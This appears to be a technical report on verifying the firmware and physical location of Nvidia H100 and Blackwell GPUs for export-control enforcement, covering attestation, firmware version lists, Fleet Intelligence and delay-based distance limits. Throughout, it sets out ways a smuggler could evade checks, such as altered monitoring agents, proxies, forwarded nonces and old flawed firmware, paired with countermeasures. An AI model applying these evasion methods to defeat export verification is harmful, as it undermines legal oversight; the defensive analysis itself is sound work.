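In 2026, lripoll96 posted a failed check from an H100 on Google Cloud. The GPU had VBIOS release 96.00.CF.00.01, which is below that minimum. The only mismatch was at index 9, where Google Cloud warns of a reboot fault, and the GPU had passed the day before, so the firmware's age did not cause the failure.

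### Does a pass mean "up to date"?

NVIDIA makes a stronger claim for its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. It says that daily or on-demand integrity checks ensure that every GPU has a known-good configuration that is "untampered with and up to date". NVIDIA describes a process in which NRAS compares each GPU's signed measurements with the RIMs and returns a pass or a fail.

A pass is good evidence that nobody has tampered with the measured firmware. It would also show that the firmware was up to date if Nvidia revoked the RIM for each release as soon as a better one came out, or if Fleet Intelligence compared version numbers with a list of current releases. Nvidia's announcement doesn't describe either practice. For NRAS, version 3.0 of Nvidia's claims has 31 entries for each GPU, which include its driver and VBIOS releases but not whether those releases are current.

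The announcement also recommends checking that drivers and firmware are consistent across a fleet. This check would find a single GPU that had missed an update, but it would pass a fleet in which every GPU runs the same two-year-old release.

### Three GPUs and two policies

Suppose a location verifier checks three H100s. The first runs VBIOS 96.00.D9, and the second runs 96.00.5E, an old release that Nvidia also signed. The third runs an altered copy of 96.00.D9, which the GPU's owner signed with a stolen Nvidia key so that it would start. The measurements below are invented.

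| | Current GPU | Outdated GPU | Altered GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBIOS release in the report | 96.00.D9 | 96.00.5E | 96.00.D9 |
| Measurement in the report | 9c41 | 2a6e | 77b0 |
| Measurement that release's RIM permits | 9c41 | 2a6e | 9c41 |
| Result of a plain match | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Result of a match with a minimum of 96.00.D9 | Pass | Fail, outdated | Fail, mismatch |

The owner of the outdated GPU might try to get past the minimum by changing the release in the report to 96.00.D9. The GPU signs that field, so he can't edit it afterwards. Even if a bug in the old firmware let him change it before signing, the verifier would fetch the RIM for 96.00.D9. That RIM permits 9c41 and not 2a6e, so he would have to falsify the measurement as well.

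The verifier should distinguish outdated firmware from altered firmware, because an outdated GPU usually needs an update and an altered one needs an investigation. Nvidia's command-line attestation tool allows this. Its *Introduction* explains that users can supply their own policy, written in the Rego language, and that a policy failure has its own error code. The sample policy requires secure boot to be on and debugging to be off, but it sets no minimum version, so a location verifier would have to add one.

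The location verifier also has to run the policy on its own computer, since a suspect owner could delete the rule from his copy. It should take the versions from the verified claims, not from the plain-text copy that the tool writes beside the signed report when it collects evidence, because an owner could edit that copy.

### Why one minimum version is not enough

The same August release notes give a different VBIOS version for each group of products that support CC mode:

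| Product | VBIOS release |
|---|---|
| H800 | 96.00.5E.00.02 |
| H20 | 96.00.D0.00.06 |
| H100 and H200 | 96.00.D9.00.XX |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 97.00.C5.00.XX |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | 98.02.81.00.01 |

The letters appear to be hexadecimal digits, so 5E is 94, D0 is 208 and D9 is 217. If a verifier required at least 96.00.D9 on every Hopper GPU, it would reject H20s and H800s that meet Nvidia's minimum. If it lowered the requirement to the H800's 96.00.5E.00.02, it would accept very old firmware on an H100. Any Blackwell GPU would pass either test, however old its firmware, because Blackwell's version numbers start at 97.

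The verifier therefore needs to know which product it is checking. The H100, H200, H20 and H800 all use the GH100 chip, so the model field in the verdict may not distinguish them, but the board codes in the VBIOS RIM's name probably do. An owner gains little by passing off an H100 as an H800 to get the lower minimum, because the H100's measurements would have to match a RIM for the H800.

A program that compares driver version numbers as text, character by character, can reject a newer driver as outdated. For example, Nvidia tells owners of Hopper GPUs with repaired memory to move from releases such as 550.90.12 to 550.127.05. The program would rank 550.127.05 lower, because 1 comes before 9, and reject the update.

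Nvidia also maintains several driver branches at once, and a new release in an old branch can contain fixes that an earlier release in a higher-numbered branch lacks. In the 2026 forum thread *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, an operator lists servers running at least five driver releases from branches 535, 575 and 580, and asks for the minimum patched version in each branch. A location verifier would need the same information.

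Finally, security notices for Nvidia's eight-GPU HGX boards often give the version of the whole firmware bundle, such as 1.8.0, while the GPU's report gives the VBIOS release, so someone has to match the two. Nvidia's notes match bundle 1.8.0 to VBIOS 96.00.D9 on the H100 and H200, but published mappings can contain mistakes. In March 2026, Lenovo Press, which publishes technical guides for Lenovo's servers, corrected the VBIOS version it had given for bundle 1.7.0.

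A list of accepted releases for each product handles these complications better than a single minimum. The rule would be:

**accept if match(report, RIM(v)) and v ∈ L(p, t)**

Here v is the pair of driver and VBIOS releases in the report, p is the product, and L(p, t) is the list of pairs that the verifier accepts for that product on date t. The list can include a patched release from an old branch, leave out a faulty release from a new branch, and drop a release on an announced date.

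### Holds, revocations and missing RIMs

Nvidia could instead make an old release fail for everyone by revoking the certificate of that release's RIM or by putting the certificate on hold, which Nvidia can later reverse.

Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the status of each RIM, and one possible status is CERTHOLD. According to Nvidia's change log for NRAS, a hold marks a driver that Nvidia has shared before its official release. A reader could mistake the hold for a suspension over a security problem, but the driver may be too new for general use rather than too old.

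Until December 2024, NRAS passed a GPU whose RIM was on hold. Since version 3.3, such a GPU fails unless the request includes a header that allows holds. The command-line tool and NVIDIA's older local verifier each have a matching option, which is off by default.

Nvidia lists no error code specifically for a certificate hold. In the OCSP standard, a hold is a type of revocation, so NRAS probably returns code 5002, which Nvidia lists for a revoked certificate. Nvidia says that NRAS sends an empty claim with any error code. If the requester has allowed holds, the GPU can pass, and the verdict contains a warning. A suspect owner who submits his own report to NRAS can add the header that allows holds, so a location verifier that accepts verdicts from owners should check for the warning.

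Revocation would suit old firmware much better. According to Nvidia's troubleshooting guide, if the OCSP service reports a RIM's certificate as revoked, the driver or VBIOS is no longer usable and the user must switch to another version. Someone verifying location would want this for a release with a serious flaw. But revocation would also affect every customer who relies on attestation, including a hospital whose software refuses to send records to a GPU that fails the check. So Nvidia has a commercial reason to save revocation for emergencies.

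Nvidia would also need to have signed that release's RIM with a certificate it didn't use for any acceptable release. Otherwise, revoking the certificate would disqualify acceptable releases too. Nvidia has presumably used separate certificates for pre-release drivers, because otherwise putting those drivers on hold would block official releases.

RIM certificates can also expire, and NVIDIA advises users to update if the certificate for their driver or VBIOS has expired. Short-lived certificates would limit how long each release stays valid, but they would retire sound firmware as quickly as flawed firmware.

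Nvidia could also withdraw a RIM from its server. NRAS would then return code 5009, which means it cannot find the RIM. It would presumably return the same code for an H200 whose VBIOS release never had a RIM. The change log for Nvidia's RIM Service, last updated in August 2025, records no withdrawals, but it mostly lists features rather than individual files. Withdrawal is weaker than revocation because a verifier that had kept a copy of the signed RIM could keep using it without noticing the withdrawal. Revocation would let the verifier reject that copy too, provided it requests a fresh OCSP reply.

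### Can an H100 go back to old firmware?

A security version number would make the verifier's list much simpler, because every driver branch with a given fix could share the same number. But Nvidia's claims contain no such number, and SPDM 1.1 has no standard category for one. Nvidia may keep one inside the firmware, but a verifier could use it only if it appeared in the signed report.

The chip could also enforce the minimum itself. In a typical design, it stores the minimum security version in fuses. Suppose the minimum is 5 and the owner installs a release numbered 7. After that release starts properly, the chip sets another fuse, which raises the minimum to 7. If the owner later reinstalls the release numbered 5, its signature is still valid, but the chip won't start it because 5 is below the minimum. Nobody can reset the fuse, so the owner can't undo the change. Nvidia can already set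 fuses in GPUs it has sold, which is how it repairs their memory.

It is not clear whether the H100 works this way. According to Nvidia's compatibility matrix, rollback from HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". A product brief cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is evidence that the H100 has some rollback protection. Together they make it fairly plausible that the chip refuses the older firmware, since Nvidia would raise the minimum firmware version set in the fuses at a particular release. But "not supported" could also mean that Nvidia hasn't tested the rollback, or that the older firmware can't read something the newer one has stored. Nvidia doesn't say which. A government could find out by trying the rollback on an H100 server it was willing to lose.

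Even if the hardware does block downgrades, a GPU that never received 1.8.0 can keep running the firmware it has. The note also covers only the HGX firmware bundle, so an owner could keep the latest VBIOS and still load last year's GSP firmware by installing an old driver.

Nvidia's 580.126.16 driver fails to start on one hardware revision of Hopper if the VBIOS is older than 96.00.68, according to its release notes, *Version 580.126.16(Linux)*. Nvidia lists this as a known issue, not as a security feature. An owner could keep the older VBIOS by installing an earlier driver, which a location verifier would notice only if it also set a minimum driver version.

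### Two flaws in Hopper's firmware

Nvidia's security notices in 2025 show how quickly a list of accepted releases can go out of date. Two VBIOS flaws affected HGX boards with Hopper GPUs, and one of the fixes arrived with a new fault:

| HGX Hopper firmware | Known problem |
|---|---|
| 1.3.0 to 1.5.0 | CVE-2024-0141, published in March 2025 |
| 1.6.0 | Fixes that flaw, but a GPU may drop off the server's internal bus |
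| 1.7.0 | Fixes the bus fault |
| Every release up to 1.7.1 | CVE-2025-23301, published in September 2025 |
| 1.8.0 | Outside the range that CVE-2025-23301 affects |

CVE numbers identify publicly catalogued security flaws. GCVE (2025), a database of these flaws, describes the first one as letting a tenant write to a part of the GPU that should be off limits, which could stop the GPU from working. An alert from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, gives 1.6.0 as the first fixed release. An owner who updated immediately would also have got the bus fault.

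The second flaw is more relevant to a location check. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) reports that a misconfigured VBIOS could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debugging access, and again lists loss of service as the consequence. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 4.2 out of 10 and gives its publication date as 4 September.

For Hopper, the fix was probably available before the disclosure. The affected range ends at 1.7.1, so 1.8.0 is presumably the first patched release, and Nvidia already required 1.8.0 for CC mode on the H100 and H200 in its August notes. The rollback note has the same version boundary. Nvidia may have discouraged rollback because of this flaw, but no public document connects the two.

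For Blackwell, the same August notes listed HGX firmware 1.2.0 as the version to use. RedGem's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), another vulnerability listing, shows Blackwell as affected up to and including 1.2.0. A few weeks later, a verifier that had copied its minimum version from the notes would have been accepting firmware with a published flaw. The notes give the version on which a feature works, but a location verifier also needs a list of versions with known flaws.

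None of the notices mentions a change to the affected releases' RIMs. The best evidence of whether those RIMs stayed valid comes from lripoll96's H100. When a tenant checked it in 2026, its VBIOS was 96.00.CF and the certificates for its RIMs still had the status "good". If that release belongs to a bundle older than 1.8.0, as its number suggests, Nvidia had left an affected release's RIM valid for months after disclosure. But 96.00.CF may instead be a separate build with its own fix. A location verifier can check the other affected releases by querying the OCSP service for the status of their RIM certificates.

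A low severity score should not reassure a location verifier much. The score for CVE-2025-23301 is low partly because the attack is difficult and requires local access, but a smuggler has local access to his own GPUs and plenty of time. The flaw is rated as causing no loss of confidentiality, which is some evidence that it doesn't expose the GPU's keys. However, unsafe debugging access might still let an owner interfere with running code after the GPU has measured it. The verifier should therefore probably treat this flaw as more serious than an ordinary customer would.

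The attestation report can't show whether certain flaws have been fixed. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* covers the 2026 bulletin that prompted the forum operator's question. Nvidia fixed 14 flaws in its drivers, the worst of which scored 8.8. The GPU doesn't measure the kernel driver, so requiring a minimum driver version can't show that the owner has installed fixes to that driver.

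### How long to give owners

Honest owners need time to update. They may have to interrupt long training runs, test the new release on a few machines and wait for the server's maker to approve it. The bus fault in 1.6.0 shows why a careful operator might wait for others to install a release first.

The same delay helps a smuggler, who can exploit the now-public flaw while the verifier still accepts the old release. If the verifier had allowed 90 days from the disclosure of CVE-2025-23301, firmware 1.7.1 would have passed until 3 December 2025. The verifier could have started the 90 days in August, when the fix was already available, but owners would then have faced a deadline without knowing the reason for it.

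A verifier could set the period based on what the flaw lets an attacker do. For a bug that only crashes the GPU, 90 days or more would add little risk. If a bug might expose the attestation key, the period should last only days, because a copied key keeps working as long as the verifier accepts that release. During that period, the verifier could mark a pass on old firmware as provisional and check those GPUs' locations more often.

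False rejections matter because smuggled GPUs are likely to be rare among those that fail. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 legitimate GPUs and 50 smuggled ones are still running the old release when the deadline passes. An inspector who picks a failed GPU at random has about a 5% chance of finding a smuggled one. If the verifier sends a warning first, and owners then update 900 of the legitimate GPUs and none of the smuggled ones, the chance rises to one in three. A sensible smuggler would install the update too, but the policy would still serve its purpose because he could no longer exploit the old flaw.

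A minimum version can also reduce false rejections. If the verifier requires driver 550.127.05 or later within the 550 branch, GPUs no longer fail because their memory was repaired. Before dropping an old release, the verifier should check that the replacement has a published RIM for every product on the list. It should also address its warnings to whoever controls the firmware, because a customer who rents one GPU from a cloud company generally can't update the GPU's VBIOS.

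### Who should set the list

Nvidia knows more than anyone else about what each firmware release fixes, often months before it tells the public. It can also reject a release everywhere by revoking it. But revocation would burden its customers, who mostly face a different threat from the one a location check must guard against. A flaw that takes hours of physical access to exploit may hardly matter to a cloud company with guarded buildings, so Nvidia could reasonably leave that release valid for years.

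The location verifier is better placed to weigh a flaw against the risk of smuggling. It could publish its list of accepted releases in advance, with the date each will be removed, and apply the list to Nvidia's verdicts or its own. It would still depend on Nvidia for information about flaws. Nvidia could make the job much easier by publishing, in machine-readable form, the oldest release without a known security flaw for each product and driver branch.

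Using another company's service wouldn't remove this dependence. If Nvidia leaves an old release valid, Intel's comparison against Nvidia's RIMs will also match it, so the location verifier still has to apply its own list.

An agreement between rival governments would make it harder to choose which firmware releases to accept. An American agency might add each new release to its list as soon as Nvidia publishes it. A foreign government might fear that the newest release contains something the US government asked for, and prefer an older one that its own engineers have examined. The two sides would have to agree on specific releases and on how quickly they would inspect a security fix. Until then, they would have to accept either firmware with a known flaw or firmware that one side had not yet inspected.

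## Which GPUs can be checked, and how Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does it

A list of accepted firmware releases only helps with GPUs that produce an attestation report. Both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs produce one in CC mode. Outside CC mode, Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can attest Blackwell and newer GPUs but not Hopper ones.

### What an outsider can demand of each generation

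| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation report in CC mode | Yes | Yes |
| GPUs in one confidential VM (August 2025) | One, or eight in Protected PCIe mode | One |
| Attestation through Fleet Intelligence, outside CC mode | No | Yes |
| Inventory and location through Fleet Intelligence | Yes | Yes |

NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, a guide to installing the Fleet Intelligence software, says that attestation works only on Blackwell or newer GPUs, and only on systems that are not in confidential computing (CC) mode.

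The owner of an H100 that normally runs outside CC mode can still produce a report if the server has an Intel or AMD processor that supports confidential VMs. The owner has to start a confidential VM, reset the GPU into CC mode, collect the report and then reset the GPU again to leave CC mode. A location verifier could require this once a month, but the report would describe only the firmware loaded for that session, and the owner could load an older driver's firmware straight afterwards.

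Requiring owners to stay in CC mode would avoid that problem, but it would restrict them more. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list GPUDirect RDMA among the features that don't work in CC mode. GPUDirect RDMA lets GPUs in different servers exchange data without passing it through the CPUs' memory, which is useful for training a model across many servers. Normally each confidential VM gets only one GPU. Protected PCIe mode gives it eight Hopper GPUs, but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted and works only on air-cooled HGX servers.

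Nvidia described the limit of one GPU per machine as temporary. Intel now lists both single-GPU and multi-GPU attestation for the B200, so Nvidia may have lifted the limit for Blackwell.

### Why Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest Hopper

In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia's location feature would probably appear first on Blackwell because of its expanded security and attestation capabilities. Nvidia was also looking for ways to support Hopper and the older Ampere generation. Fleet Intelligence now monitors both generations but doesn't attest them. Nvidia's documentation for the service doesn't describe Blackwell's expanded capabilities.

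The most likely candidate is the ability to produce a report outside CC mode. NVIDIA says its command-line attestation tool gets evidence through the ordinary management library, NVML, in CC mode, and can use another library, Corelib, when CC mode is off. The Fleet Intelligence software depends on Corelib.

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes offer another clue. Version 1.7 added an attestation error for when "DOE" is unavailable. The notes expand this as "Device Owner Enablement", but in PCI Express, the standard connection between a GPU and its server, DOE normally means Data Object Exchange, a mailbox through which software can send a device SPDM messages. If the notes have the wrong expansion, one guess is that Blackwell GPUs answer SPDM requests through this mailbox in normal mode, while Hopper GPUs answer only through the route that the driver sets up for CC mode.

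The reason could also be commercial, since Nvidia may not have wanted to build and test the feature for an older product. Nvidia lists attestation outside CC mode as a general function of its Attestation SDK, for "a supported NVIDIA GPU". It doesn't name the models, but anyone with an H100 could test whether the function works on it.

The restriction to systems outside CC mode is easier to understand. In CC mode, the host hands the GPU to a confidential VM, and monitoring software on the host can't reach the GPU's driver, which runs inside that VM. But the restriction lets an owner stop Fleet Intelligence from attesting a Blackwell GPU by switching it to CC mode. A location verifier should then ask for a CC mode report instead.

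Leaving out Hopper matters because much of the known smuggling involves older chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that studies illicit trade, identified $13.4 million worth of A100s, H100s and AD102-based GPUs moving through regional trade routes from 2022 to 2025. All of these are older than Blackwell, so Fleet Intelligence could not attest any of them.

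### Going through the management controller

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators monitor and restart the machine even when its main operating system isn't running. If the BMC could collect a GPU's signed measurements, a location verifier would not need the host's driver to pass on its request for them.

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* shows this working for other hardware, the switch tray that connects the GPUs in a GB200 rack. A remote verifier logs in to the BMC over a separate network port, chooses a component, and sends a nonce with a request for all measurements. The BMC forwards the request using SPDM 1.1, and the verifier downloads the signed answer when it is ready. The components include the BMC itself, the tray's CPU and its switch chips, but no GPU, so the page is not evidence that a GPU will answer the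 same way.

The separate report from an H100 board's external security chip is no substitute, because it leaves out the driver-loaded firmware.

Fleet Intelligence has an "out-of-band" collector, which works outside the host's operating system. In the notes for version 1.8, NVIDIA mentions a fault in how the collector recorded the health of GPU firmware components. Health data is much weaker evidence than signed measurements, and NVIDIA doesn't say in the notes that the collector gathers signed measurements.

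The owner also controls the BMC, so he could block a request sent this way, but he could not forge the signed answer. He also has a legitimate reason to refuse outsiders a login, since someone with access to a BMC can often restart the server or replace its firmware. A reasonable compromise is for the owner to submit the verifier's nonce himself and return the signed result.

### How Fleet Intelligence checks a GPU

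Fleet Intelligence consists of an agent, which runs on the customer's servers, and a cloud service that Nvidia hosts. A check on a Blackwell GPU works roughly as follows:

1. The customer installs the agent and the libraries it needs. A preliminary test looks for a supported GPU and a recent enough driver, but the customer can force enrolment if the test fails.
2. The customer creates a token in Nvidia's portal and gives it to the agent. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, the agent exchanges the token for a credential and stores the addresses to which it will send data, along with one for nonces.
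3. The agent starts sending data on the server's GPUs, software versions, temperatures and errors. It gets most of the GPU data through the kernel driver.
4. For attestation, the agent uses the Attestation SDK to get a signed report from each GPU, presumably with a nonce from Nvidia's service.
5. NRAS judges the reports and sends its verdict to the Fleet Intelligence service.
6. The customer sees the result in a dashboard. The check runs daily, or when the customer asks for it.

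The verdict goes directly to Nvidia's service, so the owner can't edit it. If Nvidia also supplies the nonce, the owner can't resubmit an old report with its old nonce. For a verifier who doesn't trust the owner, Fleet Intelligence is therefore a better fit than Nvidia's local verifier running on the owner's machine.

NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's source code under a licence that lets anyone change it, so customers can see what the agent sends, and a dishonest customer can make it send something else. On an ordinary server, no attestation report covers the agent.

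An altered agent could report a false temperature or driver version for a Blackwell GPU, but it could not produce the GPU's signature on a new nonce. Everything in a Hopper GPU's record comes from software the owner controls. Someone who had sold a rack of H100s to a smuggler could leave an altered agent on a cheap server at the approved site, and it would keep sending the missing GPUs' serial numbers and plausible temperatures.

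#### What the verdict covers

Even for Blackwell, the check may cover less firmware than attestation in CC mode does. NVIDIA's developer page *Get nodes overview and states* lists the claims that the service stores for each GPU. They include the VBIOS version and whether NRAS found the VBIOS RIM, but there are no equivalent claims for the driver's RIM and none for secure boot or debugging. The record lists the driver version outside the claims, with other information that the agent supplies.

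The simplest explanation is that Fleet Intelligence checks the VBIOS and not the driver-loaded firmware. This is consistent with Nvidia describing the service's RIMs only as products of VBIOS builds. The service may also receive claims that it doesn't pass on to customers. Until Nvidia clarifies this, a location verifier should assume that an owner could load old GSP firmware and still pass.

Fleet Intelligence does more to find outdated software than Nvidia's launch announcement suggests. Since version 1.1, it has checked each server against Nvidia's database of published flaws and raised an alert when it found a match. Each server's record also contains a pass-or-fail "firmware check", separate from the attestation result. Nvidia doesn't define this check. If it compares version numbers with a list of current releases, it would help justify the claim that passing GPUs are "up to date".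 A location verifier could use the flaw alerts to draw up its own list of releases, but customers can mute them, and the driver version behind an alert may come from the agent.

### How it estimates location

Nvidia has published little about how Fleet Intelligence locates a GPU. An Nvidia official told reporters in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, and TRT World added that the feature relies on the GPU's confidential computing functions. Nvidia has not said how many servers take part or how large the error is. It also has not said whether the GPU itself responds to the timing message or the software agent does, in which case the delay would measure the distance to a CPU.

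NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* shows that each server's record can contain a city, region, country, latitude and longitude. The record has no field for the margin of error or the method, so an auditor could not tell whether the position came from network delays or from looking up the server's public IP address, which is in the same record.

The difference matters because the agent can send its traffic through a proxy, a computer that forwards messages. NVIDIA documents this setting for the many companies whose servers have no direct Internet connection. Suppose an owner moves a server from Malaysia to China and leaves a proxy in Malaysia. A lookup of the public IP address would still show Malaysia. If the proxy couldn't answer by itself, delays would be harder to fake, because every message would have to travel to China and back.

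Fleet Intelligence also groups servers into "compute zones", which usually correspond to a data centre or a country. According to NVIDIA's *Inventory*, the customer declares the zone by passing its name to the agent at enrolment, and the service displays whatever it receives.

The location and the attestation result appear in the same record, but no published material describes a cryptographic link between them. The claims from NRAS contain no location, and the GPU does not sign a location. A record could therefore contain a genuine attestation pass and a false location.

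Customers can download the inventory with Nvidia's digital signature, and Nvidia's *CLI guide* gives the commands for checking the signature. A US official could use it to confirm that the customer had not edited the file after downloading it. The signature does not make the agent's data any more reliable, because Nvidia signs what it received.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia first presented the software as a way to keep GPUs busy and find failing parts. In its original announcement, Nvidia called it opt-in and customer-installed, and said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned the company about possible backdoors. Converge Digest (2026) reported that the service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge.

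In November 2026, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which gives companies a strong reason to enrol. Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status. The report also said that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software.

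On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers", cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs for AI. Customers are to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The announcement came days before Nvidia's chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about how advanced chips had reached China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

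Nvidia gives no start date for the requirement and doesn't say whether neoclouds must enrol GPUs they already own. It also leaves out other buyers, such as universities and ordinary companies with their own servers. C4ADS found that some smuggled chips had moved through research initiatives and shell companies, which might not count as neoclouds.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but hasn't said how many it could cover. If the customers of most concern owned one million GPUs, 100,000 would be 10% of them, and if they owned five million, it would be 2%. Nvidia's figure may include GPUs in the United States, in which case these percentages would be too high. For comparison, Nvidia says its own cloud fleet contains hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

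A location verifier would also want to know how many of the enrolled GPUs are Blackwell or newer, and how many of those passed their latest check. An enrolled H100 counts toward Nvidia's total but produces no signed evidence.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make Nvidia's policy a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. It was still a bill in early December 2026, when a Reuters article in The Standard reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related proposals to the annual defence bill.

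Security specialists cited by TRT World said that engineers could build location checks without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data, and Avellar and Grunewald expect the development cost to be low. Reuters noted that the bill could create new compliance costs for Nvidia, which had long resisted tighter export controls. Chipmakers would also depend on their customers, who install the software and can remove it.

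Nvidia's November announcement weakens any argument that tracking is technically impossible, at least for customers who cooperate. It is weaker evidence on whether Nvidia could track chips whose owners don't cooperate. Nvidia could comply for Hopper today if the law accepted a record from the agent as tracking. If the law required signed evidence from the chip, Hopper would need either regular sessions in CC mode or a feature that Nvidia has not announced.

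### What silence can mean

A GPU that stops reporting may be switched off, cut off from the network, or in another country. The table shows what Fleet Intelligence would probably display in different situations, inferred from the statuses NVIDIA lists.

| What has happened | Agent | Attestation | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Blackwell GPU is working normally | Online | Verified | Current |
| A Hopper GPU is working normally | Online | Unsupported | Current |
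| The server is off, or a firewall blocks the agent | Offline | Last result | Last known |
| A smuggler has moved the server and disabled the agent | Offline | Last result | Last known |
| A smuggler has moved an H100 and left an altered agent behind | Online | Unsupported | The approved site |
| The owner never enrolled the GPU | No record | No record | No record |

A harmless outage and a diverted server leave identical records. Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* tells customers whose agents can't connect to check their network settings and firewall rules, so an honest company's server could stop reporting after the company changes either. Customers can also remove a server's credentials with a single command, as Nvidia recommends when they retire the machine.

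How long a server has gone without reporting is more informative. Suppose that 100,000 enrolled GPUs sit in 12,500 servers, and that 125 honest servers are offline on a given day, along with ten that a smuggler has taken. If all but six of the honest servers return within a week, ten of the 16 still offline will be the smuggler's. An agency could inspect 16 servers much more easily than 135. These numbers are invented, but Nvidia could calculate real ones because the service logs when each agent last reported.

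The records also keep some evidence when a server disappears. If a customer chooses to have the service remove offline servers automatically, NVIDIA logs the removals, and the servers still appear in inventory reports. But the customer decides how long the service keeps data. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* gives a default of 365 days. An agency that wants to know where a GPU was two years ago should save the signed reports itself.

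A single GPU can also go missing from a server that stays online. If the driver can't detect one of the server's eight GPUs, the agent reports only the other seven. The eighth may have failed, or somebody may have sold it. A verifier can find out that a GPU is missing by comparing the serial numbers in each report with the exporter's sales records. The same comparison is the only way to find GPUs that the owner never enrolled.

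If a GPU goes too long without reporting, someone has to inspect it in person. Nvidia says it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Its chief executive defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation over suspected diversion, by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. Counting is weak evidence because smugglers have already shown inspectors dummy servers with copied labels. An inspector could instead send each GPU a nonce and check the signed reply before leaving. A Blackwell GPU should be able to respond while the server runs normally. For an H100, the inspector would have to wait while the owner restarted it in CC mode.

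## Tying a firmware report to the chip being located

A GPU's report can pass every test described so far while the GPU is in the wrong country. A valid signature on a fresh nonce shows that a genuine GPU running firmware the verifier accepts signed the nonce, but not where that GPU was or whether it was the chip whose reply a landmark timed. The owner's software carries the nonce to the GPU, so it can forward the nonce to a GPU in another building or country.

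### When a remote machine answers for a local one

Computer scientists studied this problem long before anyone proposed locating AI chips. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* describes a user who wants to know whether the computer in front of them is safe. The computer has a TPM that can sign a record of the software the computer loaded. But malware on the computer can forward the user's request to a TPM that the attacker keeps elsewhere. That TPM is genuine and reports clean software, so the user trusts the infected machine.

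Parno called this a cuckoo attack and built a formal model to look for solutions, but found none fully satisfying in practice. Fink et al. (2011), in *Catching the Cuckoo*, discuss the same attack on public kiosks. They note that attestation doesn't detect it, and look for ways to verify that the TPM is nearby.

A location verifier has a similar problem. Suppose an exporter sells GPU 8372 for use in Malaysia, and the owner secretly moves it to China. The owner could try to keep passing the check in several ways:

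| What the owner does | GPU named in the report | Delay | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has another genuine GPU in Malaysia answer everything | 3129 | Short | Comparing the GPU's identity with the sales record |
| Has a computer in Malaysia answer the landmark while GPU 8372 signs the report in China | 8372 | Short | Timing a reply that only GPU 8372 can produce |
| Forwards the landmark's challenge to GPU 8372 in China | 8372 | Long | The limit on distance |
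| Copies GPU 8372's key to a computer in Malaysia | 8372 | Short | Only evidence that doesn't depend on the key |

Nvidia's verdict includes a unique identifier for each GPU, so the verifier can already detect a substitute GPU. It is harder to stop the owner from dividing the work between a computer in Malaysia and the GPU in China. The landmark can only prevent this by timing something that GPU 8372 itself computed.

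### From delay to distance

A landmark measures the time *t* between sending a challenge and receiving the reply. The signal covers the distance twice, so if its speed is *v*, the distance *d* to whatever replied is limited by:

**d ≤ v × t / 2**

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds at most 100 km to the possible distance, and a reply that takes 30 ms must have come from within 3,000 km.

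Computing the answer took some of those 30 ms. If the verifier assumes that the GPU needs 20 ms to sign, only 10 ms remain for travel, and the limit falls to 1,000 km. But that limit is unsafe if the chip can sign faster. A GPU that signs in 5 ms leaves 25 ms for travel, enough for 2,500 km, which is roughly the straight-line distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. The verifier should therefore subtract nothing, or at most the shortest time in which anyone could produce the signature.

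The distance limit also assumes that signals travel at the speed of fibre. Microwave links carry signals at nearly 300,000 km/s, so a very cautious verifier would allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time, or 4,500 km for the 30 ms reply.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use dark fibre (spare cable that a company can lease) and other fast connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This works against a verifier who converts delays into distances using the usual speed of Internet traffic, which is slowed by indirect routes and routers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one such method, which uses each landmark's past measurements to find the most likely location. It can give a tighter estimate when the owner is honest, but a dishonest owner can fool it by using a faster connection than average. A verifier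 can avoid this by calculating the chip's maximum distance from the speed of light, which no cable can exceed.

An owner can always add delay, so a slow reply is not evidence that a chip has left the country. The verifier needs a fast reply to a nearby landmark.

#### Tests on rented GPUs

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* shows how much landmark position matters. With 30 public landmarks, the tightest distance limit for a rented GPU in Sofia was 3,168 km. That ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

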